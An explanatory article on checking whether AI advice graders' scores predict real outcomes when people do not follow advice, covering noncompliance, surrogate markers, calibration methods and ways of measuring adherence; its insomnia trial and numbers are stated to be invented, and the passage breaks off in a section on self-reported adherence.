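# Noncompliance with AI advice when validating advice graders against outcomes

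## Advice, graders, outcomes and the problem of advice not followed

An advice grader is a learned model, a prompted language model or a written rubric that scores advice. Developers rely on graders because chatbots produce far more advice than any panel of experts could read. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of language models used as graders in medicine, describes one that uses a checklist to rate the safety of answers to patients' questions from 1 to 5. The checklist covers whether the answer avoids harmful advice, includes a suitable disclaimer and refers the patient to a professional where appropriate.

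Researchers usually test a grader by checking whether its scores agree with those of experts or other graders. A harder test, which few have tried, is whether people who receive highly scored advice go on to do better. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) argues that people who evaluate chatbot dialogue have put much effort into measuring whether judges agree, but have hardly examined whether quality scores predict the outcomes they are meant to serve.

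Advice mostly works by getting people to do something, but many people ignore the advice they receive or follow only part of it. This makes it difficult to validate an advice grader against outcomes, because a disappointing result may mean that the advice was poor or that it was good but nobody acted on it. Statisticians call this problem noncompliance and have dealt with it in drug trials for decades.

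### Five quantities

Five quantities are enough to state the problem:

- $X$, the situation: whatever the adviser has on record about the person when the advice goes out.
- $A$, the advice the person receives, where "no advice" counts as one of the options.
- $S$, the score that the grader gives to that advice in that situation.
- $D$, adherence: the extent to which the person does what the advice recommends. In the simplest case it is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
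- $Y$, the outcome: what happens to the person afterwards.

Logged data are records of past cases that contain $X$, $A$, $D$ and $Y$. An analyst can add $S$ at any time, since the score depends only on the situation and the advice, not on what the person went on to do.

All five quantities appear in an experiment on everyday advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. $X$ was what participants had reported about themselves and their problem, and $A$ was GPT-4o's advice. Two to three weeks later, participants said whether they had followed the advice ($D$) and completed well-being questionnaires ($Y$). As a grader, the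 team trained a small language model on ratings from licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and counsellors. It separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy.

The advice was fine by that standard. A manual review of the responses that the grader flagged found possible harm in only 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote. Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, but their well-being at follow-up was no better than that of the hobby group. This is weak evidence that the grading failed, because the grader measured harm, and harmless advice can easily be useless. The hobby group, which served as the control, also received advice. GPT-4o gave them tips about hobbies, and 59.5% reported following them.

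The clinical case is more complicated because a clinician receives the advice but a patient bears the outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks notes as the clinician enters them and raises a red alert over anything that looks dangerous. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The adjusted estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes no effect.

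The scores were high, but adherence was uneven and the outcome barely changed. The uneven adherence may partly explain the result, and Agweyu and colleagues allow that it could have diluted the effect. They also mention that treatment failures were rarer than expected, that care at these clinics was already good, and that two weeks is a short time in which to see a difference. The main comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

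The same clinics had this problem with an earlier version of the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of that version in which staff rated 85 of 100 outputs 4 or 5 out of 5. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors' notes recorded many cases of clinicians not acting on correct, usable feedback. The clinic network then rebuilt the tool so that it ran automatically and interrupted clinicians over serious problems. In a study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the new version. Among these clinicians' patients, 3.8% reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% among patients of clinicians without the tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

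How much advice people follow varies widely between settings. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of randomised trials of prescribing software, found that clinicians' adherence ranged from 17% to 74% in the five studies that quantified it. Adherence also depends on how advice is presented, as well as on its content. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, conclude that because an algorithm's help affects outcomes through human behaviour, a null trial result sometimes means only that the tool delivers its help badly.

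### Potential outcomes, confounding and randomisation

To say that advice helped someone is to compare what happened to them with what would have happened otherwise. Jerzy Neyman formalised this comparison in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without randomisation. On their account each person has a potential outcome for every piece of advice they might receive. Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome a person would have after receiving advice $a$. The effect on that person of receiving $a$ instead of nothing is then

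$$Y(a) - Y(\text{none}).$$

Nobody can observe this difference, since the person either received the advice or did not. One of the two terms is always missing.

Adherence has potential values too. $D(a)$ is what the person would do on receiving advice $a$, and it can differ between pieces of advice. For example, many people who would give up an evening coffee if advised to would not get up at five. Wang and Baiocchi write the outcome as $Y(D(Z))$, where $Z$ records whether the clinician saw the algorithm's recommendation. They assume that seeing it can affect the patient's outcome only through the clinician's decision. They also suggest running the algorithm and recording its recommendation when the clinician does not see it. This is useful for testing a grader, because the cases without advice can then be scored too.

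Researchers can't observe the effect of advice on an individual, so they compare groups, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the advice. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both what people do and how they fare, distorting the comparison. In the GPT-4o experiment, participants who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but Luettgau and colleagues warn against concluding that following it caused the difference. People who were already ready to change their lives may have been more inclined to act on a suggestion and more likely to feel better anyway.

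The study's own data support this warning. In the control group, people who followed tips about hobbies also did better than those who did not, and the gap was if anything larger than among people given personal advice (0.17 against 0.11 on the study's well-being scale). If the content of the personal advice were responsible, the gap should be larger in the group that received it. Following any advice may be good for people, or people who report following advice may also tend to report feeling well, whether or not either report is true. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

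The same problem arises in hospitals with TREWS, an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a study at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cautions that some confounding may remain because nobody randomised the clinicians' response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* offers a plausible source of confounding, a small or overwhelmed care team. Such a team would answer alerts late, and its patients might do worse with or without an alert. Adjusting for how ill the patients were does not correct for how busy the ward was.

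Randomisation solves this problem for whatever the researcher randomises. If a coin toss decides who receives which advice, then motivated and unmotivated people end up in every group in roughly equal proportions, and so do people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. The average outcome among people who received $a$ is then a fair estimate of the average outcome if everyone had received $a$:

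$$E[Y \mid A = a] = E[Y(a)].$$

This requires that one person's advice not affect other people's outcomes. That assumption is doubtful for two people with insomnia who share a bed, and Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out that clinicians at the same Kenyan clinic picked up habits from one another.

The larger limitation is that randomisation determines $A$ but leaves $D$ to the person, since researchers can decide who hears a suggestion but rarely who acts on it. A comparison between the randomised groups is therefore free of confounding, but a comparison between followers and non-followers within one group can still be confounded.

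### An invented trial of advice for insomnia

The trial below is an invention, and so is every number in it. A researcher randomly assigns people with insomnia to one of three groups. One group receives advice A, a demanding sleep programme to which the grader gives a high score. Another receives advice B, to cut down on caffeine, which gets a low score. The third receives no advice. (Advice A and advice B are thus two of the values that the variable $A$ can take.)

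Advice A has a real counterpart in sleep restriction therapy, in which patients limit their time in bed to roughly the hours they actually sleep. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia*, an analysis of 241 trials, lists sleep restriction among the components that may be beneficial. The therapy is hard to follow. In *The Adherence Conundrum of Sleep Restriction Therapy for Insomnia*, Looman, Klau and colleagues (2026) studied 54 patients who were told to cut their time in bed by an average of 122 minutes and cut it by 93. Another 19 had dropped out of the trial. Patients who kept closer to their prescribed hours did not improve detectably more, and Looman and colleagues suspect that beyond a certain dose extra precision adds little. The invented trial avoids this uncertainty because it stipulates what each action does.

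Of every 100 people, 20 would follow advice to do either A or B, 50 would follow only advice to do B, and 30 would follow neither. If they take no action, 50% of the first group recover, 40% of the second and 20% of the third. Doing A raises anyone's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, and doing B raises it by 10. For simplicity, nobody would follow advice to do A but refuse advice to do B, nobody takes either action without being advised to, and advice has no effect on people who ignore it.

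| What they would follow | People | Recover with no advice | Recover when given A | Recover when given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 20 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Only B | 50 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Neither | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 36 | 42 | 43 |

With no advice, 36% recover. Advice A changes behaviour only in the top row, where the recovery rate rises from 50% to 80%, and this raises the overall rate to 42%. Advice B changes behaviour in the top two rows, where the recovery rate rises by 10 points each, and the overall rate is 43%.

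The grader ranked the two actions correctly. For any person in the trial, doing A is better than doing B by 20 percentage points. More people recover in the group that received B all the same, because a gain of 30 points for 20 people makes 6 extra recoveries and a gain of 10 points for 70 people makes 7. The ordering is also fragile. If 24 people in 100 were willing to follow A instead of 20, advice A would yield 7.2 extra recoveries and come out ahead, although neither the programme nor its score would have changed. (The percentages are true rates, free of sampling noise. A real trial would need something like 38,000 people per group to detect a difference of one point reliably.)

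An analyst who looked only at recovery rates would conclude that the grader had ranked the advice in reverse order. A defender of the grader would reply that it was meant to judge the recommended action. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) finds a similar gap in how developers design algorithms to assist human decision-makers. They often design as if recommendations took effect directly, and pay less attention to how recommendations change what people decide.

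The analyst and the defender are answering different questions, and the invented trial raises three. The first is what effect giving the advice had. Comparing the randomised groups measures this directly, and trialists call it an intention-to-treat comparison. The second is what effect following the advice had. The coin toss helps only indirectly with this question, as an instrument that prompts some people to act. The third is how A compares with B among people who would follow whichever advice they were given.

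That last question concerns the 20 people in the top row, who form what statisticians call a principal stratum. They are the only people in the trial who would carry out whichever action the adviser recommended, so they are the only ones for whom the better action is also the better advice. Researchers can identify them from the records only in the group that received A, because nobody else in that group followed the advice. In the group that received B, they are mixed in with 50 others who also cut down on caffeine, and in the group that received no advice, they look like everyone else.

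## How a grader is checked against outcomes

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards* that agreement with raters, the usual test of a grader, captures only one aspect of the grader's validity. High agreement means that the grader can stand in for the rater, but it doesn't show that the rater was right about what helps people.

Psychologists say a measure has criterion validity when its scores predict an external result that is not itself someone's opinion. For advice on insomnia, that result is whether people sleep better.

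Testing whether a grader agrees with experts and testing whether its scores improve outcomes require different studies. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), graders predicted experts' overall impressions of counselling sessions with a rank correlation of 0.53, without any training data from that field. The paper does not establish whether the scores help anyone learn to counsel, and leaves that question to a long-term controlled study.

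One grader can be more useful than another without having higher agreement, even when no people are involved. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used graders to train small language models. In 10 of 16 comparisons, graders that rated answers from 0 to 10 produced better models than graders that gave true-or-false verdicts, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. But a larger model scored the trained models, so the study compares one kind of grade with another.

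### Tests against what people did

A few recent studies check graders against people's behaviour. Most come from commerce, like the matchmaking-platform study that compared quality scores with sales. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) calls agreement between grader and humans necessary but not sufficient, and reports a five-week experiment on tens of millions of members of a viewing service. Members who saw explanations that had met the grader's standard watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles than members who saw no explanations, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but weak evidence that the grader works, because nobody received explanations that had fallen below its standard.

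*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), apparently a vendor's audit of its own product, describes a problem with testing graders on past web page experiments. In published collections of these experiments, the new design usually won. A grader that always prefers the new design is therefore about 75–85% accurate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between designs. The only version of the vendor's grader that passed six weeks of testing then had an inconclusive result on new data.

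*Adapting from Downturns* (2026) studied a setting closer to advice, text conversations with a crisis line. A language model graded how well the conversations had ended, and the researchers compared the grades with signs that the texter had stopped replying. The rank correlation was 0.47, and 94% of the abandoned conversations scored 3 or lower. However, the grader had read the conversations, including the silences, so it was recognising bad endings rather than predicting them. The data do not show what the texters did next.

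*APeB* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents personalise their work, compares rubric scores with a measure of task success. Models that succeeded more often earned higher rubric scores, but the benchmark keeps task success as its main outcome and uses the rubric only to diagnose failures. This is sensible when success is easy to observe, but with advice it rarely is.

### What a correlation with outcomes estimates

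Suppose an analyst has logged data and scores every piece of advice in them. The correlation between $S$ and $Y$ summarises in one number how closely scores and outcomes move together. A calibration curve is more detailed: for each score $s$, it gives the average outcome among people whose advice received that score. If advice affects people only by changing what they do, which is the exclusion restriction, the curve is a sum of two terms:

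$$E[Y \mid S = s] = b(s) + p(s)\,\tau(s).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the average outcome these people would have had without advice, $p(s)$ is the share who followed the advice, and $\tau(s)$ is the average gain among those who followed it. Only $\tau(s)$ reflects how good the recommended action is.

The other parts can matter a lot, as the numbers from the invented insomnia trial show. Suppose the log comes from a clinic instead of a randomised trial, and the clinic's nurses can tell who is willing to do a demanding programme. They give advice A, which the grader scores highly, to the 20 people in 100 who would follow it, and advice B to the other 80. In the first group 16 people recover (80%), and in the second 31 do (about 39%). The grader seems very good because the gap is about 41 points. But 17.5 of those points would have been there without any advice, because 50% of the first group would have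 recovered anyway, compared with 32.5% of the second.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same inflation in a benchmark of 5,000 prompts. A grader's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both scores and labels was between prompts, since every model responds poorly to some prompts. A grader that gives those responses low scores raises its overall correlation, even if it can't identify the best response to a given prompt. Using the grader to choose one response out of four achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

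An adviser has to compare different advice for the same person, which is the harder comparison. Landesberg could measure it because every prompt had several labelled responses. A log of advice records only one outcome per person, so it doesn't allow the same direct measurement.

A correlation near zero is no easier to interpret than a high one. The grader may be poor, so $\tau(s)$ does not rise with the score. The grader may be good but the advice it scores highly hard to follow, so $p(s)$ falls as $\tau(s)$ rises, as in the randomised version of the insomnia trial. Or the outcome may be too rare, too distant or too noisy to show a change, whether or not people follow the advice. The Kenyan clinic trial left several of these possibilities open.

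An analyst can at least correct for noise. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a team that changes an AI product many times and wants to know whether each change's effect on a grader's score predicts its effect on users. In an illustrative example, the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variance in the true effects on users, but noise in the team's estimates of both reduces the apparent figure to 24%. The team can correct most of this reduction by subtracting the known noise variances before computing the correlation.

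Schultzberg then applied the correction to 183 real headline experiments from Upworthy, a media site. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was whether they clicked. The corrected figure was 2.3%. Noise can't explain this result, because the experiments measured both grades and clicks fairly precisely. Noncompliance can't explain it either, because clicking was the outcome itself, not a step toward it. The remaining explanation is the grader, or at least its rubric, which favored informative headlines even though being informative did little to predict clicks. Schultzberg knew of the mismatch in advance and allows that a rubric aimed at engagement might do better.

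### The score as a surrogate

Medical researchers have long used surrogates, which are outcomes they can measure in place of the ones they want to know about. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) gives the example of fatty liver disease, where a blood test can spare patients a biopsy. A grader's score is also a surrogate, but an unusually early one because it is available before the person has read the advice.

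Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed the classic criterion for a surrogate in 1989. Its central condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. With advice as the treatment and the score as the surrogate, this becomes

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Two pieces of advice with the same score must lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This requirement is hard to meet for a grader that scores only the merit of the action. If two actions are equally beneficial but people take one of them twice as often, both pieces of advice get the same score but lead to different outcomes.

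Using several surrogates at once can make the condition more plausible. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out this approach in 2019 and called it the surrogate index. The analyst first takes data that include both the early measures and the final outcome, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures. The index is the model's prediction. The analyst then computes it for everyone in an experiment whose final outcome is not yet known, and compares the average between the randomised groups. For insomnia advice, the index could combine the grader's score with a record of what people did in the first week and a sleep diary from the second, so that it reflects low adherence that the score alone misses.

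The index gives the right answer under two assumptions. The measures it combines must together satisfy a version of Prentice's condition, and they must predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the earlier data. Researchers can't test either assumption in the experiment while its final outcomes are missing.

A surrogate that satisfies Prentice's criterion may still be useless for choosing between changes to a product. Schultzberg proves that the criterion can hold exactly within every experiment even when a change's effect on the score can't be used to tell whether it helps or harms users. This can happen when the relation between score and outcome differs from one change to the next. Effects on the score can also match effects on users perfectly even though the criterion fails in every experiment. A team that plans to release changes based on scores therefore needs a record of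 past changes of the same kind, with the effects on scores and on users measured for each.

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a new policy raises a score that correlates positively with the outcome, yet the outcome gets worse. A policy here is a rule or system that decides what advice each person receives. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) traces the theory to Chen and colleagues, who derived conditions for the paradox in 2007. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between the surrogate (here, the score) and the outcome does not in general guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction. Later work found testable conditions that rule out the paradox on average, and bounded the share of individuals who could be harmed despite a favourable surrogate.

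In the clinic with perceptive nurses, a single policy change produces the paradox. Under the nurses' policy, 47 people in 100 recover, 16 of them with advice A and 31 with advice B. A manager notices that 80% of people who receive the highly scored advice recover, and orders the nurses to give it to everyone. The average score rises, but recovery falls from 47% to 42%, because 50 of the 100 people would have cut down on caffeine but ignore the sleep programme they now receive.

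### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* treats the paradox as a problem of transfer. One study measures both the surrogate and the outcome, a second relies on the surrogate, and the researcher must somehow make sure that the relation found in the first has survived in the second. Causal Judge Evaluation is a method for checking this for language-model graders instead of taking it on trust. Landesberg is one of its developers. It works as follows:

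1. A cheap grader scores every response from an existing policy. The team also obtains an expensive, trusted label, which the developers call the oracle, for a small slice of the responses.
2. On that slice, the team fits a curve $f$ that converts scores into expected labels. In its basic form the curve may not fall as the score rises, and its average over the slice must equal the average label. The team can also feed in other information, such as the length of the response, since graders often favour long answers.
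3. The team generates fresh responses from a new policy, scores them with the cheap grader, converts the scores with $f$ and averages the results. This is the estimated level of the new policy.
4. The team obtains a few more labels, roughly 50 to 200, for responses from the new policy. It subtracts the predicted label from the actual one in each case, and tests whether the mean of these residuals is zero.
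5. If the mean is not zero, the team fits a new curve for that policy or refuses to state its level. It may still report where the policy ranks.

The fourth step works because the error in the estimated level is, by simple arithmetic, the mean residual:

$$E_{\text{new}}[Y] - E_{\text{new}}[f(S,X)] = E_{\text{new}}[Y - f(S,X)].$$

A team with labels for every response would not need the grader. A small labeled sample is enough to test whether the mean is zero, but even if it is, the curve may be wrong for some kinds of people.

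The developers tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people talk to anonymous language models. Five policies answered every prompt: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the same model run again with a different random seed, one with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and one instructed to be unhelpful. With labels for only 5% of responses, the method ranked 99% of pairs of policies correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The average across all the settings the developers tried was 94%. Calibration mattered most for estimating uncertainty. Nominal 95% confidence intervals computed from raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

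The residual test also worked. The second, third and fourth policies passed, and the unhelpful one failed. Its mean residual was −0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the calibrated scores made it look far better than it was. The developers refused to state a level for it, but it still ranked last.

The "oracle" was GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which rated each response from 0 to 100. The cheap grader was GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model. The benchmark therefore shows that a small model's ratings can stand in for a larger model's. Nobody acted on any of the roughly 25,000 responses, so the calculation included no real-life outcomes. A related paper, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, has the same limit because it uses human labels as its gold standard. It compares calibration with an older correction based on a grader's error rates and finds that calibration is often more reliable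 for the same budget.

The same five steps work mathematically if the label $Y$ is a life outcome, such as recovery from insomnia, instead of a rating. But while GPT-5 can rate a new response in seconds, a team can observe a life outcome only after someone has received the advice, decided what to do about it and lived with the result. The audit in the fourth step therefore becomes a small trial of the new policy.

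Old logs are a poor substitute for that trial. The developers also tried to evaluate new policies from logged responses alone, giving more weight to responses that the new policy was likely to produce. Even with calibrated scores and stabilised weights, this method put only 47% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. The logs contained few responses like those the new policies typically gave, and the developers' estimates of each response's probability were unreliable.

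Audits also have to continue. Schultzberg notes that when a team releases changes based on scores alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those changes, so it can't see whether the relation between scores and outcomes has drifted. Schultzberg proposes sending a random fraction of these changes to a full experiment anyway.

In the clinic where the manager ordered advice A for everyone, the audit would have caught the error. The calibration curve predicts 80% recovery and the true rate is 42%, a residual of −38 points that 50 patients would be enough to detect. But declining to report a recovery rate would not have been enough, because the uncorrected scores also rank the new policy far above the old one, when it is 5 points worse. In the benchmark, the ranking was correct despite a failed test because the unhelpful policy was so bad, and real advice policies will seldom differ that much.

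### When adherence changes

Changes in adherence can also cause errors that are smaller than the manager's and much harder to see. If the clinic gave everyone advice B, 70% would follow it, and the 10-point benefit to each of them would raise overall recovery by 7 points, to 43%. Suppose a second clinic gives the same advice to people whose records look the same and who would recover at the same rate without it. Many of them work night shifts and rely on coffee, which their records don't show, and only 35% follow the advice. It therefore raises overall recovery by only 3.5 points, to 39.5%. The advice and its score are the same at both clinics, so a calibration curve from the first predicts 43% at the second, which is 3.5 points too high.

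The residual test would detect this discrepancy with enough data, but probably not with the 50 to 200 labels that Causal Judge Evaluation suggests. When the outcome is whether someone recovered, the mean residual from 200 people has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is as large as the discrepancy. A test at the 5% level would then detect it about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detection, the second clinic would need around 1,500 outcomes, even if the first clinic's curve had no error.

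The test can also miss a change in adherence because it uses only the mean. If adherence rose from 70% to 90% among retired patients and fell from 70% to 50% among an equal number of shift workers, the residuals of +2 and −2 points would cancel. Testing each group separately would solve this, but the clinic would have to know which groups to separate and would need enough outcomes from each.

Even if the second clinic collects 1,500 outcomes and finds the shortfall of 3.5 points, it can't tell from the test what caused the shortfall. The same shortfall would appear if 70% of patients followed the advice but cutting down on caffeine helped only half as much there, or if the patients were sicker and only 32.5% would have recovered unaided.

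The grader might also have changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that replacing the model behind a grader can reorder the things it scores, so that no single conversion formula restores the old scale. A grader's accuracy can also differ between two systems. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a grader is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise good answers when they come from a new system, so a true improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25. Scoring more answers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

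Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the grader has changed, the team should recalibrate it. If the action does less good at the second clinic, the grader is overrating it there. If fewer people follow the advice, the grader may still rate the action as accurately as before, and the clinic should perhaps reconsider how it delivers the advice or which advice it gives. At the second clinic, where 35% follow advice B, giving it produces 39.5% recovery, while giving advice A produces 42% if 20% still follow it. Advice A would then be the better advice to give there, although B was better at the first clinic and both scores are unchanged.

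Telling the explanations apart requires data from the second clinic that the residual test does not use. A randomised group without advice would show whether unaided recovery is lower at that clinic. Adherence records would show that the share of patients who followed the advice had halved, if both clinics measured adherence the same way.

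## What counts as following advice

To follow advice, a person has to receive it, understand it, accept it, carry it out and usually keep it up. A record may capture any of these steps, so two clinics can measure adherence differently. If someone on a sleep programme gets up at six for three days and then stops, a survey on day two will record that they followed the advice, but a survey on day fourteen will not.

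It can even be unclear whether a clinician saw the advice. In the earlier study of AI Consult in Kenya, Korom and colleagues describe an infant who died after the tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw these alerts, because alerts did not always appear on screen in the first weeks.

### Advice lost in conversation

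Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much is lost in the early steps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups worked through the scenarios with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice.

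When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

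Some of the loss was not nonadherence, because users never received good advice to follow. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added to it later in only 7 of those.

The rest of the loss came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. In at least 47% of those conversations, the participant then named no relevant condition. Many participants may have accepted the advice without being able to tell which part of it was right. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking a suggestion at random. A grader that looks for the correct condition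 anywhere in the transcript would give a high score even to conversations where the participant failed to name it.

The illnesses were imaginary, so the study can't show whether people would have carried out the advice or kept it up. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better. Simulated participants would not have revealed the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well in different scenarios than real people did.

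### Full, partial and no adherence

A person adheres fully if they do everything in the advice that applies to them, as specified and for as long as specified. They do not adhere if they do none of it. Everything in between is partial adherence, a broad category that included more than half of the reviewed cases in the later Kenyan trial.

An analyst who wants a yes-or-no value for $D$ has to choose a threshold for how much of the advice a person must follow. On average, the insomnia patients whom Looman and colleagues studied cut their time in bed by 76% of the prescribed amount. The average patient would therefore count as following the advice under a 75% threshold but not under an 80% one. Analysts should choose the threshold before they see the outcomes, because otherwise they can pick the one that makes the advice look best.

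Conditional advice needs a separate category for cases where the condition is never met. Suppose an adviser tells someone to see a doctor if a cough lasts more than two weeks, and the cough clears up in one week. This person has neither followed the advice nor ignored it. Counting such people as non-followers because they never saw a doctor would make non-followers look unusually healthy, while counting them as followers would make the advice look better than it is.

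### Compliance and coincidence

A person complies with advice when they take the recommended action because of it, so $D(a) = 1$ and $D(\text{none}) = 0$. Sometimes the person would have taken that action anyway, so both values are 1 and the match is a coincidence. These two cases look the same in a log.

In the invented insomnia trial, everyone who followed the advice was assumed to have done so because they received it. Suppose instead that 10 of the 70 people who cut down on caffeine after receiving advice B would have done so anyway. The log would still show 70 followers, but the advice would have changed the behavior of only 60, so it would produce 6 extra recoveries per 100 people instead of 7.

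One way to distinguish people who followed advice from those who already agreed with it is to ask them, before they see the advice, what they would do. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer was probably influenced by it.

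When the advice matches a person's first answer, this design reveals little. In a pilot for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), ten students made yes-or-no decisions, and none changed their mind after a model agreed with them. The researchers then showed advice in the main study only when it contradicted the participant's first choice. This is efficient, but it leaves out cases in which agreement gives someone the confidence to act. The method is also harder to use outside the laboratory, where a first answer is only a statement of intention. People who say they will cut down on coffee often don't, and advice may make the difference. A randomised group that receives no advice shows how many people take the action unprompted, which solves this problem for groups but not for individuals.

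### Weight of advice

When the advice is a single number, psychologists measure how far it moves someone's judgement. They call this the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, hears 500 km from an adviser and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

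People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when the description suggested it would be good. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* applied the weight of advice to clinicians' estimates of the chance that a patient would survive two weeks.

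The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason, since a person who sticks to their first answer and a person who follows the advice would look identical. Studies differ in how they treat movement away from the advice. If the person in the example had settled on 350 km, the formula above would give −0.5, which *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* would round up to 0. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute differences, which would give 0.5, the same as if the person had moved the same distance towards the advice.

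The method of averaging can change which adviser seems more influential. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with help from an "enterprise" AI or a "personal" one. When the researchers averaged the weights on advice within each participant and then across participants, the personal AI was slightly ahead, 0.41 to 0.38. A pooled regression put the enterprise AI ahead, 0.65 to 0.55, because the regression counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast. The confidence intervals of the pooled weights overlap widely, so neither ranking is secure.

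Weight of advice does not work for advice with several parts. Suppose an adviser tells someone with insomnia to get up at six, stop napping and give up evening coffee, and she does only the last two. The formula needs a single scale from her old routine to the recommended one, and there isn't one. Counting the parts she followed gives two-thirds, but that is far too high if getting up early provides most of the benefit.

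Parts of a piece of advice can also depend on one another. A patient who stops taking an old drug but never starts its replacement has followed half of the advice, and may be worse off than if he had ignored all of it. Recording each part separately is safer. An analyst who needs a single number can weight the parts by their expected benefit, as long as he fixes the weights in advance.

### How each way of measuring adherence goes wrong

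Self-reports are cheap to collect and cover what people do at home, which is why the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o relied on them. But people forget, and some falsely say they followed advice because they want to please whoever is asking. People who feel better may also be more likely to remember following it.

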